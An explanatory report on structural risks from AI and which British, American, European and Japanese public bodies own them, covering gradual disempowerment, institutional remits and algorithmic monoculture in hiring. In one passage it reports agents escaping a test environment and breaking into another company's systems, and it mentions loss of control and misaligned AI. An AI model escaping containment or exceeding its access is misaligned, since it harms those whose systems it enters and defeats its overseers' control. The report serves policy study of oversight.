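# Who is responsible for AI's structural risks when government AI institutes focus on security?

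## What is a structural risk, and when does a public body own one?

A structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is a risk that arises from how AI changes incentives, institutions and the balance of power. It can arise without a malicious user or a faulty system. If a law firm stops taking on trainees because an AI model does their work, the model is working as intended and the firm is acting legally, but aspiring lawyers lose a way into the profession. Misuse risk, by contrast, is the risk that someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm.

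A public body's remit is the set of subjects that the law or ministers have told it to work on. Britain and the United States both have government AI institutes whose remits centre on security threats such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. These institutes rely heavily on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. Unemployment and a gradual shift of power towards a few companies fall largely outside that work. Another body may be responsible for them, but finding out requires a definition of these effects and a standard for deciding when a public body is responsible for them.

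### Accident, misuse and structure

In the late 2010s, most writers on AI risk divided it into misuse, where people abuse the technology, and accidents, where the technology goes wrong. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added a third category, structural risk. Its example of an accident is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes, and its example of misuse is a deepfake, a realistic but synthetic video or recording, made for political disruption. Its example of structural risk is the outbreak of war in 1914. On one prominent account, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which pushed even defensively minded states towards war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so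 the example helps explain what a structural cause is but doesn't prove that one led to the war.

A policymaker would have to change something different to prevent each of the three kinds of risk. Preventing misuse means changing a malicious person's motives or access, and preventing an accident means making an engineer more careful or more competent. But with a structural risk, replacing any one of the people involved would leave the danger about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may explain more than whatever set the snow moving.

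They also describe how AI and structures affect each other. If AI helped one state track another's missile submarines, the second state might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, and a war could follow in which no AI system took part. Structures can also affect AI, as in the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that it had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

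The Uber crash also shows why the category's boundaries are unclear. The crash looks like an accident because some of the engineers' choices were plainly poor, but it also looks structural because the market and the company rewarded those choices. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, treats structure as a perspective one can take on any risk. On that view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. In the discussion below the post, one of its writers added that harm comes from bad intent, incompetence or incentives, often all three, and that nobody can say precisely when one of them is "mostly" the cause.

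Researchers also disagree about how the choice of term affects blame. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected to calling harms "accidents" when developers could foresee them, since a known side effect is not an accident. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that "structural" can imply less blame than "accident", because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

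The vagueness objection succeeds against sorting every harm into a single category. It is a weaker objection to asking whether a harm would remain without malicious users or faulty systems. Some harms would, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* itself lists monopolistic markets and the erosion of privacy among those that need neither malice nor incompetence. Shah's point is harder to dismiss. When nobody has done wrong, courts and police have nobody to pursue, and the harm becomes someone's responsibility only if a government makes it so.

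Official documents use "systemic risk" in different senses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic risks", meaning those that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. This is close to the structural category. The European Union's AI Act instead applies the term to general-purpose models that pose "risks of large-scale harm". A duty under the Act to manage systemic risk therefore does not necessarily include monitoring the job market.

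AI developers have tended to leave structural risks to others. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines these risks as harms that no human or AI intends, and whose causes build up slowly enough to leave, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. The company excludes them from its safety plan on the grounds that most are unlikely to have a single technical solution, and that people may first have to settle politically what would count as a solution.

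### Four effects

Job displacement is the loss of jobs, or of openings that would have existed, because AI does the work. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that AI may make it increasingly attractive to substitute capital for labour. Each employer who does this acts lawfully, and has more reason to do it as the model performs better. Lost openings are especially hard to see because no one is dismissed. The evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which predates December 2025, showed no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing.

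Epistemic dependence is reliance on AI for facts, reasoning or judgement so heavy that people or institutions can no longer check its output or do without it. A model that is nearly always right can cause this dependence more easily than a poor one, because checks seldom find an error and people lose skills they do not practise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny.

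Experts seem unsure how to score this effect. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists over three rounds, letting them see one another's reasoning and revise their ratings. "Overreliance and unsafe use" came eighth when the whole panel chose its top concerns, but twentieth of 24 risks by severity. Panel members rated severity only within their own fields. Saeri and colleagues suggest the severity scale may have missed part of what worried people.

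Power concentration is a shift of economic, political or coercive power to a few firms, officials or states because of AI. It can happen without a conspiracy. If AI brings increasing returns to scale, large companies grow larger by serving customers well, and the profits buy more computing power and influence. The panel that Saeri and colleagues surveyed put the chance of catastrophic harm from "power centralization" between 2025 and 2030 at 18 per cent if governments and companies carried on as before, and at 11 per cent if they took practical, cost-effective measures. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democratic norms. These figures are the panel's judgements and have no track record of accuracy. One panel member thought the risk was unusually hard to reduce because the organisations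 that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

The last effect is the gradual loss of human oversight, meaning people's ability to understand, correct and stop decisions made by AI systems. Suppose each reviewer at a benefits office checks twenty automated decisions a day. The system proves accurate, so the office raises the number to two hundred, and then to two thousand. Reviewers still sign every file, as the rules require, but they no longer check the decisions. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) applies the same logic to private life, where people hand over more decisions as AI gets smarter, until deciding for themselves only brings worse results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places sudden loss of control in a separate category, under malfunctions. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), the gradual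 loss has no single agent behind it and no single defining event, so managing it would depend largely on how society adopts AI and on whether people's basic needs are met.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that these effects could amount to much more than nuisances that societies learn to live with. Its hypothesis is that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces human participation in them.

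Kulveit and colleagues argue that markets and governments, for all their failures, broadly give people much of what they want, but that nothing guarantees this. They attribute it to two forces. The explicit force includes voting, boycotts and consumer choice. The implicit one is that these systems need people to function. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of it. Firms pay people because they need their work, and then compete to make what those people want to buy.

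States, too, have depended on their citizens for taxes, for soldiers and officials, and for voluntary compliance with the law. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence helped to make governments more inclusive. A state that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator depends on police, who can refuse to follow orders.

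AI weakens the need for people. If machines do most of the work, they also generate most of the tax revenue, and if machines staff the security forces, fewer people can refuse orders. The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and can be less responsive to its citizens. Competition adds pressure for this change, since a company that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that does not, and governments face similar pressure from rival governments. Where markets or states already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. People's losses in one system can then worsen their losses in the others. At the end of the process, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case cannot secure their own subsistence. All of this could happen while each AI system did what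 its operators asked.

The oil-state parallel supports only part of this. Rentier states show what happens when a government needs its citizens less, but they still need human officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has ever seen a government that hardly needs its citizens at all. Evidence from current deployments is also thin. *How are AI agents used?* (March 2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for AI agents (systems that act with limited supervision), judged that the structural risks of agents were still mostly theoretical.

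Tom Davidson makes the main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that although wages may vanish, some people will still own capital, AI can invest it for them, and governments can tax whatever AI earns. The heads of the leading states and AI companies are also few enough to coordinate, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of trouble. He therefore finds gradual disempowerment convincing only if AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers or users do not share, or if some people end up holding power over the rest. He guesses that either of those outcomes is ten times more likely than everyone losing power after alignment is solved.

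Kulveit's reply, in *Also very rough response*, depends partly on what "aligned" means. He accepts the objection if it means that AI carries out the considered wishes of humanity as a whole, but he thinks the danger remains if it means that AI does roughly what its developer wants and approves. Ownership and taxation both require a state to enforce them, so people without wages would depend on the state more than they do now. Davidson answered that property already depends wholly on the state. A participant writing on Kulveit's behalf replied that wages make a difference, because a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

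Kulveit adds that formal power can come to mean little in practice. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, though the King has little say in it. Another participant objected that English kings lost their power through rebellion and an execution. The example still shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it is weaker evidence that power can be lost without anyone noticing.

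This dispute has limited bearing on the question of public responsibility. Even if Davidson is right, most people may still lose influence, and the result is power concentration. The practical disagreement is about timing. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a slow process will damage the means of response. Davidson thinks it leaves time to observe and respond, but even this less worried view requires somebody to be observing.

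Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the argument on sociological grounds, saying that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the protest, conflict and political reaction that new technologies have usually provoked. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mainly to explain why it might fail: companies that gain from automation can spend their gains on shaping policy and opinion. History suggests Jedlička is right that people will react, but their reaction may be poorly aimed or come too late. One useful reaction would be to give a public body the duty to monitor an effect and the power to act on it, and whether such a body exists can be checked country by country.

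### A test of ownership

Saying that "government" should deal with a problem does not settle who will. The specialists whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave governments, regulators and standards bodies, taken together as one group, a median rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for responsibility across most AI risks. Such a rating leaves open which department or agency has to do something on Monday morning. A stricter standard is that a public body owns an effect when it meets four conditions:

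1. It measures the effect, or has a duty to work from another body's measurement.
2. It reports publicly on what it finds.
3. It has the legal power or the money to act.
4. It answers to someone for the result.

A body that meets all four criteria is an institutional owner, and one that meets only some is a partial owner. This test is for comparing arrangements across countries and has no legal standing. A body can fail it and still do everything its remit requires.

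Britain's central bank, the Bank of England, owns inflation in this sense. It sets monetary policy to meet an inflation target of 2 per cent. If inflation moves more than one percentage point from the target, the Bank's governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, explaining why and what the Bank is doing about it (Bank of England, *Exchange of letters between the Governor and the Chancellor regarding CPI Inflation*, 2026). This rule has been in force since 1997.

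The governor, Andrew Bailey, has had to write such letters repeatedly. Bailey (2025) wrote one in December 2025, the day after the Office for National Statistics reported inflation of 3.2 per cent for November. Bailey (2026) wrote again on 30 April 2026, when the rate had risen to 3.3 per cent, and pointed mainly to motor fuel prices, which conflict in the Middle East had pushed up. The Chancellor's reply, HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), has the same date and notes the Bank's forecast that inflation would dip and then return to 3.3 per cent in the third quarter. The governor also answers to Parliament. In *Report to the Treasury Committee*, Bailey (2026) accounted to MPs for the previous 15 months of policy.

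Inflation is a good comparison because it too arises from a vast number of lawful, uncoordinated decisions. The Bank did not cause the fuel prices of spring 2026, but its governor still had to explain them. In their survey, Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, but under this test an owner need not have caused the problem. It need not solve the problem either, since inflation stayed above target through all these letters. The comparison is limited because power concentration, unlike inflation, has no agreed index or numerical target. Applying the test fairly to AI therefore means accepting several imperfect indicators instead of one good number.

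The same case includes a partial owner, the Office for National Statistics. It measures inflation and publishes the figure, which satisfies the first two conditions, but it cannot change interest rates and no minister asks it to explain why prices rose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is in a similar position on job losses and human autonomy. It gathers and publishes the evidence, but it makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* page notes, and its writers have no powers to use. A regulator can also be a partial owner if it has strong powers over companies but no duty to find out whether an effect is growing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that the biggest obstacle to changing structural pressures within a country was usually a shortage of resources and competence among regulators. A body that lacks the resources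 or competence to use its legal powers does not meet the third condition.

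## What do government AI institutes cover, and what do they leave out?

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he explained it in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee and in a written statement to Parliament. No Act of Parliament defines the institute's duties, so these two short texts come closest to a formal remit.

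### What the British remit includes and excludes

In the letter, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He announced a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and told the institute to test models from any country, whether open or closed.

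Citing the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Kyle also warned that risks might come from the models themselves if people were not directing them. The remit therefore covers loss of control as well as misuse.

Kyle said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. His written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), says slightly more mildly that the institute's work "doesn't centre on" them. Neither wording bans the institute from working on these subjects. In both texts, Kyle assigns the work to two other schemes in his department. They are the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias, and a programme on AI assurance, meaning ways of checking that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. Both schemes provide support and cannot order a company to change a model.

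Neither text mentions jobs or dependence on AI for knowledge and judgement as a subject for the institute or anyone else, though bias was referred elsewhere. Kyle told Parliament that government had a responsibility to use its influence over AI "to defend our democratic way of life", which might cover concentrated power, but he didn't assign that task to a particular body.

Kyle's claim that the new name better described priorities the team had "always focussed on" is only partly right. The founding mission, which the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes in *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances". It called for "sociotechnical infrastructure", a term that covers a technology's social setting as well as its engineering. The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety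 Institute* (2023), went further and made societal impacts, such as biased outputs and effects on democracy, one of the priorities for evaluation. The paper also included the dangerous capabilities and loss of control that Kyle stressed, so he kept most of the original programme but shifted the focus away from societal impacts.

The institute also lacked authority under its old name. Gilbert + Tobin report that a parliamentary committee welcomed the young institute's progress but worried about gaps in its powers to test models and how little it had disclosed about its results. The institute had stressed that it would not designate any system as "safe".

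### Research that goes beyond the remit

The AI Security Institute's research programme makes the label "security-only" hard to defend, though the label would be fair if the 2025 letter were the only evidence. *Our Research Agenda* lists Societal Resilience and Human Influence as risk domains, alongside cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that could serve both medicine and weapons, for example), criminal misuse and autonomous systems.

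The AI Security Institute defines Societal Resilience as the study of risks that emerge when advanced AI systems spread widely and "interact with economic and societal structures", which is very close to the definition of structural risk. Human Influence covers AI that manipulates, persuades or deceives people, or influences them without their noticing. On its website, the institute also asks how AI could "reduce individual autonomy", which brings the work close to epistemic dependence.

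How far the institute could go in this direction depends partly on which of two wordings in its agenda applies. The institute first gives weight to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm "or" threaten national security, and a few paragraphs later it describes its domains as those that could cause such harm "and" threaten national security. Mass unemployment could qualify under the first wording because of its scale, but under the second, someone would also have to show that it threatened national security. The difference may just be loose drafting, but no minister has publicly said which wording applies. The agenda's other criteria are whether the most advanced capabilities make a risk worse and whether a government research body is best placed to work on the remedy.

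In *Navigating the uncharted*, the AI Security Institute's Societal Resilience team sets out its priorities. It describes its task as monitoring how people and organisations use advanced AI and giving the government evidence-based risk assessments. The team holds that the greatest risks of new technologies arise mostly from how people deploy and adopt them, and rarely from the technology itself. It says there is a lack of reliable data on deployment and adoption.

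The team chose four subjects to begin with:

- critical overreliance, where operators of energy grids, supply chains or telecommunications networks come to depend too heavily on AI for important decisions;
- emotional dependence on AI companions and other humanlike systems;
- fraud and crime;
- instability in financial markets as AI agents make more of the decisions.

Only the third is security work in the ordinary sense. Critical overreliance is directly relevant to two of the four structural effects, because an operator who can no longer check an AI's advice depends on it and has lost some ability to correct it. Emotional dependence differs from epistemic dependence, though a person who trusts an AI companion may stop checking its claims.

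The labour market comes lower on the team's list. The team writes that it is "also interested in monitoring" AI's effects on jobs and on the information ecosystem, along with its use in education, healthcare and justice. It chose its first four subjects because current or near-term systems could cause serious harm in those areas, and because it thinks it can feasibly track and reduce that harm. Concentration of power is missing even from the longer list. The omission is understandable because the team wants to run experiments and collect usage data, and a shift of power towards a few firms is difficult to study in either way.

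A minister has told the institute to leave bias largely to others. Nobody has told it either to study the labour market or to leave it alone. It studies overreliance as a priority, although neither of Kyle's texts mentions the subject. That work is less secure than it looks, because the institute says its list of domains may change as new evidence comes in, and dropping the Societal Resilience domain next year would not go against Kyle's instructions.

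*AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), describes the AI Security Institute's primary role as testing new models before and after release. The institute reports £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million for outside grants, but it does not say how these are divided between security and other work. The government's latest addition points towards security. Ministers announced a capability for responding to incidents involving AI agents after several such incidents in the summer of 2026, including one in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the machine-learning company Hugging Face. Rough notes that one news outlet compared the capability to first responders for cyberattacks.

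Of the four conditions for ownership, the institute partly meets those on measuring and reporting. It passes findings to policymakers and publishes many of them, but it acknowledges in its agenda that the work is too sensitive for it to publish all its methods and objectives. That secrecy is reasonable for biological weapons, but it would be a handicap for a structural effect, where the public needs to know how fast things are changing.

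### "Demonstrable risks" in the United States

The American counterpart has changed its name twice. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

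The second change was mostly to vocabulary. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the new term incorporates the existing statutory definition of AI, so the legal scope stays the same until Congress amends the statutes. An official reference to "SI systems" therefore includes ordinary AI.

When the Commerce Department rebranded the U.S. AI Safety Institute, Lutnick complained that national security had long been a pretext for censorship and regulation, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. Yet FedScoop, a federal technology news site, judged that the new centre's primary role was more or less the same as the institute's. There is good evidence for that view, since the institute had already set up a taskforce on national security testing in November 2024, under President Biden. NIST's *U.S.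 AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its subjects as nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The taskforce's first members came from the departments of defence, energy and homeland security and from the National Institutes of Health, but not from any agency responsible for employment or competition. By May 2026 it had grown to more than ten agencies.

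The institute never covered labour, which the Biden administration handled separately. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for a report on risks to consumers and the labour market, according to The Verge, which ETCentric quotes in *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The president's Council of Economic Advisers was responsible for the labour report. Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office.

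NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's current remit. The centre serves as industry's main point of contact for testing, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. In these evaluations, it is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list is open-ended, but the focus on "demonstrable" risks favours those that a tester can show in a single model. A tester can show that a model finds a software flaw, for example, but cannot show in the same way that it will leave fewer openings for trainee accountants in five years' time.

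Other parts of the remit have more to do with national advantage than with safety. The centre compares American systems with those of adversaries, tracks the adoption of foreign models and looks for hidden malicious behaviour in them. It also represents the United States abroad against what NIST calls "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". The centre studies how AI power is distributed between countries, but it is instructed to keep the United States ahead. Its functions do not include examining whether a few American companies are gaining too much power at home.

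As in Britain, the staff do some work that the word "security" does not suggest. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes six teams. Four deal with agent security, chemistry and biology, cyber capabilities, and the assessment of frontier models, and a fifth manages partnerships. The sixth, Applied Systems, studies AI in real workplaces through field tests of what users prefer and "uplift studies", which measure how much more people get done with AI than without. Uplift studies could help labour economists, since large productivity gains might lead an employer to hire fewer people. The same gains might instead lead the employer to expand, and the studies end too early to show which happens. None of the six teams was hiring when NIST updated the page on 30 September 2026.

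Kyle moved bias out of the British institute's focus, but it has had a small place in the American programme. In December 2025 the centre's planned work included "measuring foreign political bias in models", according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. So a security remit can include political and social questions when a government sees them as a matter of foreign influence.

In June 2026, the American government showed that it could go well beyond voluntary testing. An executive order that month called for a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic take its two most advanced models off the market, and they did not return until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About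 the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

This is real power to act, and Britain has nothing like it. But export controls exist mainly to protect national security and foreign policy, and they would be poorly suited to dealing with a model that replaced call-centre workers in Ohio. The secrecy is also a problem under the ownership test, because a body that acts without publishing its reasons is hard to hold to account.

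### A wider definition in Europe, and other priorities in Asia

Unlike the British institute, the European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under the Act, the Commission can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and classes the British institute as "pre-deployment evaluation" and the Act as "comprehensive regulation".

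The Act's definition of systemic risk covers actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole", provided the harm can spread at scale. Severe job losses might well count as harm to society as a whole. But the risk must also be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If thousands of firms cut hiring by using cheap models two years behind the most advanced ones, the damage could be large and still fall outside the definition.

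The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out steps for applying the definition. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is binding either way. Developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. For the most capable models, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The first three would be familiar to staff at the British and American institutes. The fourth overlaps with the British work on human influence, but it concerns models that distort people's beliefs or behaviour, so it may not cover an honest model that makes its users dependent.

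Signatories must also look for further systemic risks. The code is unusual in that its examples include risks to economic security and democratic processes and risks from concentration of power. Some of the world's largest AI companies have therefore agreed to consider power concentration. The weakness is that each company decides whether its own model creates such a risk, and to find one it would in effect have to report that its success was a danger to society.

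Some Asian governments took up subjects that Britain later stopped focusing on. Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, published a *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* that September. It lists ten things for evaluators to examine, including fairness and inclusion, security, privacy, explainability and the prevention of misinformation. In 2024, Singapore placed its institute in a university research centre, and its media and technology regulator ran an exercise in which people from nine Asian countries tested language models for cultural stereotypes.

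These examples suggest that a broader "safety" remit might not have addressed social effects, contrary to a common assumption about the British renaming. Fairness testing examines how a system treats the people who use it or are subject to its decisions. It doesn't measure job losses, so a recruitment model could pass every fairness test in Tokyo or Singapore and still lead an employer to close its personnel department by automating its work.

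The table sets the four bodies' published subjects against the four effects. It shows what each covers, and says nothing about how well.

| Body | Job displacement | Epistemic dependence | Power concentration | Gradual loss of human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AI Security Institute | Secondary interest of one team | Research on overreliance and human influence | Not among its risk domains | Research on controlling models and on overreliance in critical systems |
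| United States: CAISSI | Productivity studies, without counting jobs | Tests of user preferences, but no stated work on dependence | Compares countries, not companies' power at home | Tests the security of AI agents, not the quality of human review |
| European Union: AI Office, under the Act and code | Outside the four compulsory risks | Manipulation is compulsory; dependence is not | An example of a further risk for companies to consider | Loss of control is compulsory; its gradual form has no separate entry |
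| Japan: AI Safety Institute, under its 2024 guide | Not among the ten perspectives | Misinformation and manipulation | Not among the ten perspectives | Explainability and verifiability |

The right-hand column needs some caution. Research on whether engineers can control a model is useful to anyone who wants people to stay in charge, but it is about the model's behaviour. In the benefits office, reviewers sign thousands of files without reading them. The model does nothing wrong there, so testing its behaviour would not reveal the problem.

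### Ten gaps, and who answers for the institute

In October 2026, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry into AI security risks and Britain's arrangements for handling them. It heard first from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then from representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then from the UK's AI institute and senior officials, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

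The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The committee praised the institute's research but said that it "is not a regulator". The institute depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. The committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

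The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework:

1. no definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds;
2. no statutory power to gain access to models;
3. no independent verification of companies' safety claims;
4. too few controls on training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release;
5. no requirement for evidence of safety before release;
6. no mandatory reporting of incidents;
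7. no power to restrict or halt deployment;
8. weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work);
9. inadequate liability and redress;
10. too little protection for whistleblowers.

None of the ten gaps is about jobs, dependence, concentrated power or the gradual loss of human oversight. Nearly all concern what a developer does with a particular model and what the state can do about it. The first gap could most easily cover structural effects, because a government that had to define unacceptable harm could include a collapse in entry-level hiring, for example. Closing the seventh would give people a way to stop a dangerous system, which is part of human oversight, but it would not help if they had stopped paying attention.

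The report presents AI's economic effects as a benefit. The committee opens with "the prize", citing estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. It then turns to "the peril", beginning with rogue actors, biological weapons and software flaws. Higher output per worker benefits the country as a whole but may hurt some workers, and none of the report's ten gaps covers that possibility. However, this is the first report in a series, and the committee had already held a hearing in April on AI and the future of the workforce.

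Two months earlier, another committee had criticised the rest of the system, to which Kyle had sent the work on bias. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), many regulators deal with some harms from AI but "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI". It found the law patchy and confused, with gaps that leave some people unable to get redress. Its examples included software that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Without co-ordination, each body may assume that a subject the institute leaves out is another body's responsibility.

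Ministers have not committed to a new law. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but Rough records that the government had introduced no such legislation by October 2026. It had taken powers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but had not yet used them. Writing as minister for AI in September, Narayan (2026) called the safety and security of the British people the government's "overriding priority" and kept "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration.

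Even the institute's place in government has become harder to pin down. The AI Security Institute's website placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, Kyle's old department, but a reorganisation has since merged science with business and trade in a new department. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, addressed her letter of 4 September, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), to Kanishka Narayan at both the new department and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government. Narayan's own letter to the business committee, nineteen days later, carries only the Cabinet Office's address. Neither letter places the institute in either department. Narayan is plainly the minister to ask about AI, and MPs on two committees have been asking him, but their questions in those letters were about escaped agents, conflicts of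 interest and regulation, and none asked him to account for AI's effect on jobs.

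## Why can testing a model miss what it does to society?

A wider remit would not be enough for the institutes to detect AI's effects on society, because they rely on capability evaluations, which each measure one model under test conditions. A model's effect on society also depends on how many people use it and what they stop doing once they have it. Most thresholds and reporting rules are also poorly suited to these effects, because they are designed for sudden events with identifiable causes.

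### Ten employers and one screening system

Suppose ten employers each use software to screen job applicants, and each system wrongly rejects 10 per cent of qualified people. A qualified applicant applies to all ten. If the systems err independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If all ten employers buy the same system and it wrongly rejects the same people every time, the chance is 10 per cent. Out of a million qualified applicants, 100,000 would then be rejected by all ten companies.

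Testing the systems one by one would show a 10 per cent error rate in both cases, and the average qualified applicant would get one wrongful rejection out of ten in both. But if the errors are independent, about 65 per cent of qualified applicants get at least one wrongful rejection and practically nobody gets ten. If the system is shared, 90 per cent get none and 10 per cent get ten.

Much depends on what employers buy and which staff they keep. In the table, human readers also wrongly reject 10 per cent of qualified people, independently of the software.

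| How the ten employers screen | Error rate found by testing | Chance that all ten reject a qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent systems | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Two independent systems, five employers each | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| One system at nine employers, human readers at the tenth | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| One system at all ten | 10% | 1 in 10 |

When the last employer still using people to read applications replaces them with the software, an applicant's risk of being rejected by every employer rises tenfold, even though the software and its test result stay the same.

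Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes Kyle Behm, a job applicant rejected by one company after another. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down for a mental health condition.

The best field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants through online games measuring traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 current employees. The models recommended against about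 42 per cent of applications. The average position drew about 2,400 applications, so an employer was unlikely to look again at those the model had recommended against.

Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent got a negative recommendation every time. Bommasani and colleagues compared such figures with a baseline that kept each position's rejection rate but applied each decision to a different, randomly chosen person. The real share of people rejected every time was higher than the baseline for every number of applications they examined. If ten decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate, all ten would go against the same person in roughly one in 6,000 cases, compared with the observed one in 25.

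Few of these people had been assessed by the same model twice. Companies shared 42 of the models, but hardly any applicants applied to two employers that used the same one. Different models from the vendor, pymetrics, still tended to give the same results, partly because it stored each person's game results and reused them for up to 330 days. An employer that buys a separate model from the same vendor may therefore get a less independent assessment than it expects.

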